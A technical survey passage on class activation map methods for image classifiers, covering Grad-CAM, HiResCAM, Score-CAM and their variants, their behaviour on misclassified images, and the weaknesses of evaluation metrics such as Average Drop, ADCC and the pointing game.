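Suppose a channel has the value 4 in an upper and a lower cell, and the head computes the logit z = 3 × upper − 1 × lower = 8. The lower cell reduces the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and −1 to get a channel weight of 1, so its map has the value 4 in both cells. Ablation-CAM also gives a weight of 1, because removing the channel removes the whole logit. HiResCAM multiplies the gradients and activations cell by cell (written ⊙), which gives 12 and −4. These add up to the logit, and the ReLU then sets the lower cell to zero. Averaging can therefore also hide a negative contribution, even in methods whose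 channel weights can be negative.

HiResCAM scores perfectly on the blind network because the gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows. Draelos and Carin prove more generally that, at the last convolutional layer of any network whose head is a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the logit. This is because the map's values before the ReLU add up to the logit, apart from the bias. With average pooling before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original CAM all give the same map. The guarantee does not hold for heads with several fully connected layers.

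HiResCAM and Grad-CAM were compared on two networks modified so that the head had one fully connected layer and no average pooling. Online workers saw pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For 16 of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map 14%. Potted plants were the clearest exception, at 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. The difference can be misleading. On chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

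Taimeskhanov and colleagues also describe a fault in HiResCAM. Nine rows of cells have a zero gradient, so the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network is blind to only 24%. HiResCAM can never highlight the other 37%, even though it can affect the network's output through connected cells that draw on large areas of the image. HiResCAM's score of zero on the test therefore overstates its accuracy, because the test penalizes values in the blind region but not gaps elsewhere. HiResCAM also depends on gradients, so a saturated cell gets no weight however much it contributed.

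Gradient-free methods can test positions instead of giving each channel a single weight. Recipro-CAM keeps one position at a time and scores the result. In the blind network, all the disconnected positions would give the head the same empty input and get the same low value. Shap-CAM would give each of them exactly zero, because removing a position the head doesn't use never changes the score. Both methods would place the evidence in the five connected rows, however far down the picture it came from, so their maps would be blank in the same area as HiResCAM's.

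## Maps for misclassified images and low-scoring classes

A class activation map is computed for one target class, so a misclassified image has at least two maps to choose from. The map for the predicted class shows which regions supported the wrong answer, and the map for the true class shows any regions that supported the right one. A heatmap of a misclassified image is hard to interpret unless the caption names the target class.

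### Predicted class or true class

Wang and colleagues took a picture labelled "bicycle" that a network had classified as "person" and drew a map for each class. They concluded that the person was the most distracting part of the picture, and that the network linked the two classes because people appear in most of its bicycle training pictures.

The maps support the first conclusion better than the second. A claim about the training set requires a count of its pictures, like the one Selvaraju and colleagues made for doctors and nurses, but Wang and colleagues give no count. Whether the network made a mistake is also debatable, because the picture contained both a person and a bicycle and the label named only one.

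When the wrong answer names another object in the picture, the maps for the predicted and correct classes should highlight different places. If the network confuses two similar dog breeds, both maps will probably cover the same dog, and comparing them explains little. Selvaraju and colleagues used a sharper variant of Grad-CAM to draw both maps for images that VGG-16 got wrong, and traced some failures to ambiguities in ImageNet's labels. They also found that predictions that looked unreasonable often had a reasonable explanation.

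Englebert and colleagues examined misclassified images in which the predicted class was neither similar to the true class nor the class of another object in the image. They report that masking each image with its Poly-CAM map helped to explain the mistake, but they examined only a few hand-picked images.

### When the channel weights become nearly equal

A low-scoring class can get a diffuse map simply because of how the software turns scores into weights. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, one channel's masked image scores higher than the rest, and the other 511 all score the same. A channel softmax then gives these weights:

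| Scores of the masked images | Weight of the best channel | Weight of each other channel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.90 against 0 | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Probability of 0.05 against 0 | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Logit higher by 1 | 0.53% | 0.19% |
| Logit higher by 5 | 22.5% | 0.15% |
| Logit higher by 10 | 97.7% | 0.004% |

When the weights are computed from probabilities, they are nearly equal even at a class probability of 0.90, and at 0.05 the map is practically the plain average of the activation maps.

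The difference between high and low scores affects the weights more when many channels score well. If 100 of the 512 channels scored 0.90 and the rest 0, the 100 would together get 37% of the weight. If the 100 scored 0.05 instead, they would get 20.3%, compared with 19.5% if all channels had equal weights.

A softmax over channels depends only on the differences between scores, so low logits don't by themselves make the weights more equal. Logits of −3 and −4 give the same ratio of weights as logits of 9 and 8. The weights become nearly equal only if the target class's logit barely changes from one masked image to the next.

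Some software uses the class probabilities directly as weights. Low scores don't make these weights nearly equal either, because rescaling the map for display cancels any factor that all the weights share. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0001 have the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.04, so both pairs produce the same map. The weights can be nearly equal for a high-scoring class, though, because many of its masked images may have probabilities close to 1.

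Subtracting a baseline can make all the weights negative. This happens if, for example, a grey baseline image gives the class a probability of 0.1% and every masked image gives it a lower one. The map is then blank after a ReLU layer.

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, criticize Score-CAM because it "depends heavily on the model's confidence distribution". The criticism is fair, but the effect varies. Low confidence can leave the map flat, unchanged or blank, depending on the version of Score-CAM.

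### A cat at 0.2%

The Score-CAM paper gives an example of a well-placed map for a low-scoring class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 assigned a probability of 49.6% to "bull mastiff" and only 0.2% to "tiger cat", but the map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which depend on the response of the target class.

This can happen because the weights come from masked images, where a class can score much higher than it does on the whole photograph. Suppose a network with only two classes gives the photograph a dog logit of 9 and a cat logit of 3. The cat's probability is then 0.25%. If a mask hides the dog and the dog logit falls to 1, the cat's probability rises to 88%, even though the cat logit is still 3.

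The same effect can produce a misleading map when the class is absent. The earlier toy picture contained a dog, grass and sky, but no cat. These are its maps for "cat", each divided by its largest value:

| Channel weights | Face | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel softmax over logits | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Class probability | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Channel softmax over probabilities | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1 |
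| Equal weights | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With class probabilities, the map peaks on the sky. Hiding the dog left "cat" with a probability of 73%, even though a plain grey image gets the same cat logit. The effect should be weaker in a network with 1,000 classes, which would probably spread the probability freed by hiding the dog over many of them. But rescaling gives every map a peak of 1, so a map for an absent class can look as definite as any other. It helps to print the target class's scores for the full photograph and the best masked image next to the map.

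On real pictures, maps for a low-ranked true class aren't always as good as the map for the tiger cat. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) compared maps with the annotated box of the labelled object. On a picture of a swimsuit, which SqueezeNet ranked fifth, Grad-CAM scored 0.2, Grad-CAM++ 0.1 and Score-CAM 0. On a water jug, also ranked fifth, the scores were 0, 0.05 and 0.07. All three methods scored 0 on a cassette that another network ranked fourth. The paper uses these pictures to illustrate agreement and disagreement between the methods, so they don't show how often Score-CAM fails.

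### Before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also suggest that a noisy map can be a sign of a poor network. Their evidence is the VGG-16 example mentioned earlier, in which the map became more focused after fine-tuning raised accuracy from 22.0% to 90.1%. They add that training may have converged once the map stops changing.

These accuracies are for each network overall, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether either network classified this picture correctly, so the example can't show that errors make maps diffuse. Fine-tuning can also change the activation maps themselves, so the second map might be sharper even with the same channel weights.

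Broader evidence that training affects how concentrated heatmaps are comes from a different kind of map, the pixel-level gradient map. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) measures the entropy of these maps, which is higher when a map is more spread out, across 450 ImageNet training runs. Average entropy was lower in networks trained for longer. This fits the fine-tuning example, but it compares whole networks, and a better network could have more focused maps for both correct and incorrect predictions.

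### Do maps spread when the network is wrong?

Wang, Naidu and colleagues give only the label of the bull mastiff picture whose diffuse map led to SS-CAM. They don't say that the network misclassified it, so the map isn't clear evidence about misclassified images. They write that the map of a misclassified image will show the part of the picture that caused the error and help with debugging, but they don't test this.

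Other papers report scattered maps on misclassified images, based on inspecting examples. *Adults as Augmentations for Children in Facial Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2022) drew Grad-CAM maps for the true emotion. When the network was wrong, the highlighted pixels tended to be scattered, sometimes over the hair or chin. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a similar pattern in brain scans, with maps that were scattered or shifted off the tumour.

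*Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that a network confidently classified some malignant cases as normal, and that the Grad-CAM maps for those cases had no relevant activation. A rule that flags diffuse maps would miss these errors, which are among the most dangerous.

#### Measured comparisons

The largest reported difference comes from Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. They measured the entropy of Grad-CAM maps on a scale from 0 (the whole map in a single pixel) to 1 (a uniform map). The average was 0.44 for correct predictions and 0.79 for wrong ones.

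The gap is large, but the evidence for it has several weaknesses. All 3,205 images came from 16 patients, so Mehmood and colleagues present the difference as descriptive and don't test it for significance. Accuracy was about 99%, so the averages for misclassified images are based on few examples. Some figures also conflict. The entropy for correctly classified myeloblasts, a type of immature blood cell, is 0.67 in the text and 0.58 in a table. If 0.67 is right, their maps were about as diffuse as those for misclassified basophils (0.68), so one entropy threshold wouldn't work for every cell type.

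Three pathologists also rated 150 of these maps, including 15 for wrong predictions. The map reduced the pathologist's trust in nine of those 15 cases and left it unchanged or increased it in the other six. The pathologists answered the question about trust after seeing the true label, which probably made the errors easier to recognize.

A much larger study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), found almost no useful relation. It examined 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. It measured how concentrated a map was on the chest by dividing the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies, so a uniform map scores 1.

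They then measured how well this number separated correct positive findings from false alarms. In the table, 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means every correct finding ranked above every false alarm. The decision margin is how far the network's score was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Source of the X-rays | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
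| NIH, where the network was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

These figures are for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. The map was informative only in Hanoi, and the margin was better even there. Adding map concentration to a confidence-based error detector calibrated on NIH data never improved this measure by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the DenseNet-121 detector worse, because the small relation between concentration and error that the detector had learned from NIH data was reversed there.

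Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm, like a correct detection, requires strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest in both cases. However, a map spread evenly over the whole chest would still count as concentrated by their measure, so it doesn't directly test how diffuse a map is.

Among findings that the network did not report, the DenseNet-121 maps were more concentrated for those it had missed than for those that were absent. A class can therefore score below the threshold and still have a focused map, much like the tiger cat.

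Two other comparisons give no support to the idea that errors spread the evidence:

- *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) measured how much of each Grad-CAM map fell near the image border. The average was 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for wrong ones, where 1 is the level of a uniform map. With six predictions in each group, the difference could easily be chance.
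- *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that were sufficient for the network's decision. On a collection of corrupted images, these sets were larger on average for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

None of these measurements used Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM or their gradient-free successors. No one seems to have published a comparison of how far these methods' maps spread on correct and wrong predictions. Judging from the arithmetic, a channel softmax over probabilities should flatten the true class's map more than the predicted class's, because the predicted class has the higher probability on the full image. Researchers could test this by drawing both maps for a few thousand misclassified images.

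### Explaining the difference between two classes

If both maps cover the same dog, it may be more useful to ask why the network preferred one breed to the other. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the target from one class's score to the difference between two classes' scores. Eshghi and colleagues see this as part of a wider move towards explanations that compare classes.

For Score-CAM, the channel weight becomes:

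α_k = s_k(c) − γ s_k(d) − b(c)

Here s_k(c) and s_k(d) are the logits of the target class c and the reference class d on the masked image, and b(c) is the target's logit on the baseline image. The number γ sets the strength of the comparison, and γ = 0 gives an ordinary Score-CAM weight.

In the toy picture, with "dog" as the target, "cat" as the reference and the paper's default of γ = 0.6, the weights for the face, body, grass and sky channels change from 4, 3, 1 and −1 to 3.4, 2.4, −0.2 and −1.6. The finished map changes from 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0 to 1, 0.65, 0.09 and 0. The grass nearly disappears because it supported both classes equally.

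The comparison needs no extra forward passes because the network already returns the logits of all classes for each masked image. It also reduces the effect of any quantity that the network adds equally to every logit. That quantity cancels completely when γ = 1, and 40% of it remains when γ = 0.6. If the software applies a softmax to the differences across channels, the weights become positive again, so a channel that favours the reference class can contribute less to the map but cannot subtract from it.

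The subtraction has to come before the outer ReLU and any rescaling, because subtracting two finished maps gives a different result. Suppose the weighted sum in one cell is −2 for the target and −5 for the reference. The difference is 3 in favour of the target, but in the finished maps the ReLU has already set both values to zero. Rescaling each map for display also removes information about their relative strength.

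Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested the method on collections of similar classes, such as bird species and car models. They compared each target with its three most similar classes and averaged the resulting weights. To calculate relative drop, their main measure, they removed the 5% of pixels with the highest map values and subtracted the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in the target's. A higher value is better.

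| Measure | Images | Score-CAM | Score-CAM with Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | Birds-525 | 0.151 | 0.163 |
| Relative drop | CUB-200 (birds) | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Relative drop | Cars | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Energy-based pointing game | CUB-200 (birds) | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| Energy-based pointing game | Cars | 0.565 | 0.575 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the deletion scores barely changed. Relative drop also favours Finer-CAM because both compare the target class with a similar one. The pointing game provides more independent evidence, and Finer-CAM improves that score by about one percentage point.

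The benefit of comparing the target class with another class depends on which one is chosen. In a test with Grad-CAM on Birds-525, using the second-ranked class raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, while using the fourth-ranked class gave no improvement.

For a misclassified image, the obvious classes to compare are the predicted class and the true class. In the bicycle picture, a map with "person" as the target and "bicycle" as the reference would highlight what favoured the wrong answer, and swapping them would highlight what favoured the right one. Zhang, Gu and colleagues don't report separate results for misclassified images, so it is still only a reasonable guess that the method helps diagnose errors.

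### Checking a diffuse map

Three checks can help determine why a map is diffuse. They require no forward passes beyond those that produced the channel scores.

**Measure the spread of the weights.** Sahar and colleagues use a formula called the participation ratio to estimate how many positions in an image contribute to a map. It works for channel weights too:

effective number of channels = (Σ_k α_k)² / Σ_k α_k²

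Equal weights on 512 channels give 512, and a single nonzero weight gives 1. In the earlier example with a channel softmax, one channel with a probability of 0.90 and the others at 0 give about 510, while one channel with a logit 10 higher than the others gives about 1.05. For methods with negative weights, the formula should use their absolute values. If the result is close to the total number of channels, the first possible cause to check is a channel softmax applied to probabilities. Recomputing the weights from logits will show whether this caused the spread.

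**Comparing the map with the unweighted average** shows how much the scores affected it. The average is computed by adding up the same activation maps with every weight set to 1 and rescaling the sum. If the two are nearly identical, the scores have had almost no effect. This can happen even with uneven weights, if the channels with large weights resemble the rest. If the map is clearly different from the average but still diffuse, the activation maps of the few channels that contribute most are worth checking, because one of them may be active over most of the image.

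*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compares the maps for a network's first and second choices of class by measuring how much their strongest 5% of pixels overlap. It tests whether the median overlap is below 50%. On ImageNet, Score-CAM passed on ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt but failed on VGG-19. Ablation-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201.

The DenseNet result depended on which layer the maps came from. Every method passed with the last convolution, which outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the head receives. When the maps used all 1,920 channels, Score-CAM still passed, but Ablation-CAM and the standard gradient methods failed.

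A low overlap isn't always a good sign, because a blank map overlaps little with any other map. Williamson and colleagues note that Score-CAM's maps were sometimes absent in their examples, so it is important to look at both maps as well as the overlap score. They kept only correctly classified images, so their results don't provide a normal range for misclassified ones.

What a high overlap between two maps means depends on the classes. For two similar breeds, it may only mean that both scores depend on the same animal, and Finer-CAM is then a way to look for what distinguishes them. For "person" and "bicycle", nearly identical maps would suggest that the method can't separate the evidence for the two classes, and neither map would explain the mistake.

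## What the tests measure, and why some reward diffuse maps

A map that spreads over the whole image can get an excellent score on Average Drop, the most common test of these methods. The test multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that hides almost nothing barely lowers it. Much of the published evidence for gradient-free methods comes from this test.

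### A map that hides one pixel

Poppi demonstrated the problem with Fake-CAM, a method that ignores the network's scores altogether. Its map has the value 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where the value is 0. The masked image is therefore the original photograph with one altered pixel in the corner. These are the results for VGG-16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
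|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 45.51% | 35.70% | 32.87% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 24.75% | 47.00% | 9.52% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 20.10% | 36.60% | 8.82% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 5.92% | 19.56% | 11.12% |

Fake-CAM also scores best on Average Increase. Changing one pixel is about equally likely to raise or lower the class score slightly, and the measure counts any rise. Fake-CAM scores poorly on deletion but beats Grad-CAM on insertion. All its pixels but one have the same value, so both curves depend on how the software orders tied pixels.

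Real maps differ in size too. Poppi measures this with complexity, the map's average pixel value as a percentage. On ResNet-50, complexity is 42.05% for Score-CAM and 22.24% for Grad-CAM, so the test leaves nearly twice as much of the image visible with Score-CAM. The Average Drop is 8.61% for Score-CAM and 32.99% for Grad-CAM.

Map size might account for most of the 24-point gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses gradients, but its maps are about as broad as Score-CAM's, with a complexity of 43.99%, and its Average Drop is 12.82%, 20 points lower than Grad-CAM's. Size can't explain the last four points, because Score-CAM keeps slightly less of the image than Grad-CAM++ does. Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM++ is clearer on VGG-16, where it has a lower Average Drop even though its complexity is only 20.27%, against 26.33% for Grad-CAM++.

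### ADCC

As a remedy, Poppi combines Average Drop with complexity and a third quantity, coherency. To measure coherency, the software masks the image with its map, runs the same method on the result, and calculates the correlation between the two maps. It then rescales the correlation from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], so two uncorrelated maps score 50%, not zero.

The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three numbers for which higher is better:

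ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ]

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, coherency is 0.9383, complexity 0.2027 and Average Drop 0.2613. This gives

ADCC = 3 / (1/0.9383 + 1/0.7973 + 1/0.7387) = 3 / (1.066 + 1.254 + 1.354) = 0.817

or 81.7%, which agrees with the published 81.66%.

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one of its terms is close to zero. Fake-CAM's map leaves out only one of 50,176 pixels, which makes 1 − complexity about 0.00002. Its ADCC is therefore just 0.01%, despite perfect coherency and a tiny Average Drop.

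| Network | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Complexity, Grad-CAM | Complexity, Score-CAM | ADCC, Grad-CAM | ADCC, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42% | 26.13% | 15.65% | 20.27% | 53.52% | 81.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 42.90% | 12.81% | 23.04% | 41.78% | 69.98% | 77.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99% | 8.61% | 22.24% | 42.05% | 75.27% | 78.14% |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38% | 7.20% | 22.51% | 42.04% | 76.40% | 78.55% |
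| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06% | 7.20% | 25.57% | 46.86% | 76.09% | 75.38% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12% | 5.37% | 25.45% | 46.83% | 77.62% | 75.60% |

Score-CAM has a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM on every network. When map size also counts, its lead shrinks to two or three points on the larger ResNets, and Grad-CAM wins on both ResNeXt networks, which are ResNets with their convolutions split into parallel groups. Score-CAM still has better coherency and Average Drop on the ResNeXt networks, so Grad-CAM's win there depends on giving complexity the same weight as those two measures. Equal weighting is a convention, and a different weighting could reverse the result.

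ADCC doesn't rule out uninformative maps either. Suppose a map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It would leave the whole photograph visible at half contrast. If this lowered the network's confidence by 10% and the second run produced the same map, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 73%, close to the 75% that Grad-CAM gets on ResNet-50.

### Keeping the same number of pixels

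A simpler remedy is to show the network the same number of pixels for every method. The software sorts the pixels by their value in the map, keeps a fixed share (such as the top 20%) at full contrast and blanks the rest. The result then depends only on the order of the pixels, not on their exact values in the map.

For example, one version of Score-CAM gave the toy dog picture a map of 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0 for the face, body, grass and sky. Taking the square root of each value gives 1, 0.82, 0.57 and 0. The average value rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so multiplying the photograph by the new map leaves more of it visible, and the Average Drop will usually improve. But the ranking is unchanged, so a test that keeps the two highest cells would keep the face and body with either map and give the same score. Flattening the strong values in the final map, as ScoreCAM++ does, would not by itself improve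 the score on that test.

Desai and Ramaswamy's top-20% test of Ablation-CAM worked this way. Wang and colleagues' test did so only partly. They blanked half the pixels, which they describe as limiting the number of positive pixels in the map. This suggests that the remaining pixels kept their map values. A flatter map would then still show more contrast, and a map that is already zero over most of the image would show less than the limit allows.

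Researchers now have to choose what share of pixels to keep, and no single share suits every photograph. Keeping 20% would cut off most of a dog that fills the frame, but would include plenty of sky around a distant bird. To plot an insertion curve, researchers repeat the test at every share from 1% to 100%, so they don't have to choose one.

### Five values for one method

Score-CAM has no random noise and no sample count to set, so its Average Drop on a standard VGG-16 should be much the same wherever someone measures it. The published values run from 16% to 90%:

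| Source | ImageNet images | Treatment of the map | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 2,000 at random | Multiplied by the image | 16.00% | 16.88% |
| Poppi | All 50,000 | Multiplied by the image | 26.13% | 66.42% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 at random | Half the pixels blanked | 31.5% | 47.8% |
| Naidu and colleagues | 2,000 at random | No blanking mentioned | 66.03% | – |
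| Wang, Naidu and colleagues | 2,000 at random | No blanking mentioned | 90.07% | 89.69% |

Random sampling explains very little of this. If the drop for each image lies between 0 and 100%, its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points, so the standard error of an average over 2,000 images is at most 1.1 points.

Blanking is the most obvious difference in procedure, but it doesn't explain the figures. If the remaining pixels are still multiplied by the map, blanking the others removes evidence and should increase the drop. This fits Score-CAM, whose drop is 31.5% with blanking and 26.13% without, but Grad-CAM's drop is smaller with blanking, at 47.8% compared with 66.42%. If the remaining pixels return to full contrast, the network receives more evidence than before, which fits Grad-CAM but not Score-CAM. Something else must differ as well. It may be the version of Score-CAM, since descriptions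 differ on how a score becomes a weight. The framing may also differ, because Poppi crops the centre of each photograph and Wang and colleagues mention only resizing.

The gap between 66.03% and 90.07% is stranger, because those two papers share two authors, use the same network and preprocessing, and define the measure in nearly the same words. Average Increase for Score-CAM also differs, at 51.85% in one and 0.60% in the other. Part of the discrepancy would be explained if Naidu and colleagues used logits, as their impossible totals suggest, because a logit can fall by a third while the probability falls to nearly zero.

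In the SS-CAM paper, all six methods lose between 89% and 91%, so the cause is probably the test, not any one method's maps. For example, Wang, Naidu and colleagues may have multiplied the image by the map before preprocessing, which would turn the hidden areas black instead of grey. They don't state the order of these steps.

The Grad-CAM results are a clue to the 16.00%. Grad-CAM has almost the same score in that test but a drop of 66.42% in Poppi's, a difference of about 50 points for the same method and the same type of network. Dekdegue and colleagues don't name the layer or the software version, and either could affect the score. Comparing a new method's result on this measure with a figure copied from an older paper is therefore close to meaningless.

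### The pointing game

The energy-based pointing game compares the map with a human annotation and doesn't run the network again, so there are fewer steps that can differ. The results for VGG-16 still disagree:

| Source | Images | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 500 with one box and an object under half the frame | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| Naidu and colleagues | 2,000 at random | 43.07% | 42.69% |
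| Wang, Naidu and colleagues | 2,000 at random | 40.10% | 39.95% |

The exclusion of large objects does not seem to explain why the scores in the first row are higher. Large objects make the game easier, so leaving them out should have lowered those scores. The two later papers mention no limit on size, but Score-CAM scores 21 and 24 points lower in them, and Grad-CAM 5 and 8 points lower.

Pictures with several objects could explain some of the fall. If the software counts only one box, the part of the map that lies on a second dog counts as a miss. The near-ties are harder to explain this way. In the SS-CAM paper, six methods score between 39.70% and 40.27% on VGG-16, although their maps looked different enough for people to prefer one of them. Misplaced boxes would produce such close scores. ImageNet's boxes use the coordinates of the original photograph, which is usually larger than 224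 × 224 pixels, so the software has to shrink them along with the picture. Neither paper describes this step, so this explanation is only a guess. Publishing the score of a uniform map next to the others would help, because a method that scores about the same has not located the object.

### What the sanity check tests

Wang and colleagues used a sanity check from Adebayo and colleagues that randomizes the network's parameters from the top layer down. They cite the warning that visual assessment alone can mislead, but they judge the result by eye, from a figure showing the map after each stage of randomization. They don't report how strongly the maps before and after randomization correlate.

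Randomizing the top three layers of VGG-16, which are fully connected and belong to the head, leaves the activation maps unchanged, so any change in the finished map must come from the channel weights. Once the randomization reaches the convolutional layers, the activation maps also change. Even a plain average of them would then change, so it would pass this part of the check without using any class scores. Eigen-CAM would also change only at this stage.

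The early stages are therefore the informative ones for a method that differs from others only in its weights. A random head should give all the masked images similar scores, so the channel softmax weights become nearly equal and the map approaches the plain average of the activation maps. If the trained map barely changes at this point, the trained weights had little effect on it.

Passing shows that the map depends on the network's parameters, but not that it marks the right places. Score-CAM passed, yet in the later experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a region that the network could not use.

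### Photographs

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between papers, and on photographs most of them favour Score-CAM over Grad-CAM. Poppi found better insertion and deletion scores for Score-CAM on all six networks. Both measures depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. The comparison with Grad-CAM++ depends on the network. On VGG-16, Score-CAM has a higher insertion score (47.00% against 36.60%) but a slightly worse deletion score. On ResNet-50, the insertion scores are close, at 54.16% for Score-CAM and 53.51% for Grad-CAM++.

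Dekdegue and colleagues compared the methods on three networks, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC and 1,000 from each of four plant-leaf collections. Score-CAM had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and collection. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, and its last three columns show insertion minus deletion. XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to the gradient where the channel is active.

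| Images | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, XGrad-CAM | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Ins. − del., Grad-CAM | Ins. − del., XGrad-CAM | Ins. − del., Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 26.32% | 22.53% | 20.13% | 42.96 | 46.18 | 43.77 |
| PASCAL VOC | 10.97% | 4.47% | 2.97% | 47.07 | 49.89 | 55.71 |
| PlantVillage | 26.42% | 9.33% | 7.70% | 30.76 | 41.49 | 47.27 |
| Plant Leaves | 15.70% | 17.86% | 16.80% | 48.59 | 50.54 | 50.24 |
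| PlantK | 15.74% | 16.46% | 12.39% | 71.06 | 73.12 | 74.91 |
| Apple leaves | 5.41% | 5.58% | 2.58% | 9.56 | 17.71 | 16.09 |

XGrad-CAM beats Score-CAM on insertion minus deletion in three of the six collections. Poppi left XGrad-CAM out of the ResNet tests because it is equivalent to Grad-CAM on those networks. With average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so weighting some cells more than others has no effect. Yet on PlantVillage, the two methods' Average Drop scores differ by 17 points.

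If the maps came from the last layer, that difference must come from the software or the procedure. The difference is nearly as large as Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM on the same images. If the maps came from an earlier layer, the two methods themselves can produce different maps, but the results are weaker evidence about the usual way of drawing them.

Fusion-CAM, which this comparison introduces, combines the two families. It removes the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map and adds the rest to the Score-CAM map, weighting each map by how much higher the image masked with it scores than a black image. It then blends this sum with the Score-CAM map. The more closely the sum and the Score-CAM map agree at a pixel, the closer the result is to the larger of their values rather than their average. Fusion-CAM's Average Drop on ImageNet is 13.25%, compared with 20.13% for Score-CAM.

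Adding maps and taking the larger value tend to produce broader maps, and Dekdegue and colleagues describe the resulting maps as more extensive. Without a measure of map size, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from leaving more of the photograph visible. On insertion minus deletion, Fusion-CAM scores 47.86 on ImageNet, while Group-CAM scores 47.62 in about an eighth of the time.

#### Searching for the best formula

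If each test gives higher scores to a particular kind of map, a computer can search for the weights that score best on a given test. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called SyCAM that does this. It starts from the weights of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, plus versions of the Grad-CAM weights with all but the largest few set to zero. It adds or multiplies these weights, or removes their negative values, and scores each resulting formula on a chosen measure. To save time, it tries a formula on a small set of images first. A new formula replaces the current best only if its average score is higher and it scores better on at least half the images.

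Luque-Cerpa and colleagues looked for channel weights that give a low Average Drop on VGG-16, using 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM's weights gave 30.38%, and setting the negative weights to zero lowered this to 20.49%. With no channels subtracted, the map probably becomes broader, and Average Drop rewards broader maps. Score-CAM gave 16.17%, and the best formula, which adds the Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights, gave 15.63%.

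For insertion and deletion they used 3,925 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. Their versions replace or restore one patch at a time, use a blurred copy of the picture as the blank, and count the change in score so that higher is better for both. These are the results after 30 patches:

| Measure | Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Best formula found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | VGG-16 | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
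| Deletion | VGG-19 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.345 (Ablation-CAM) |
| Deletion | ResNet-50 | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| Insertion | VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.142 (Score-CAM) |
| Insertion | VGG-19 | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.142 |
| Insertion | ResNet-50 | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.544 (Grad-CAM) |

Where the table names a method, a day of searching found no better weights than that method's own. On the two VGG networks, Ablation-CAM is the best existing method on the deletion test, and Score-CAM is the best on the insertion test. This makes sense because Ablation-CAM chooses its weights by removing evidence, much as the deletion test does, and Score-CAM chooses them by showing evidence on its own, much as the insertion test does.

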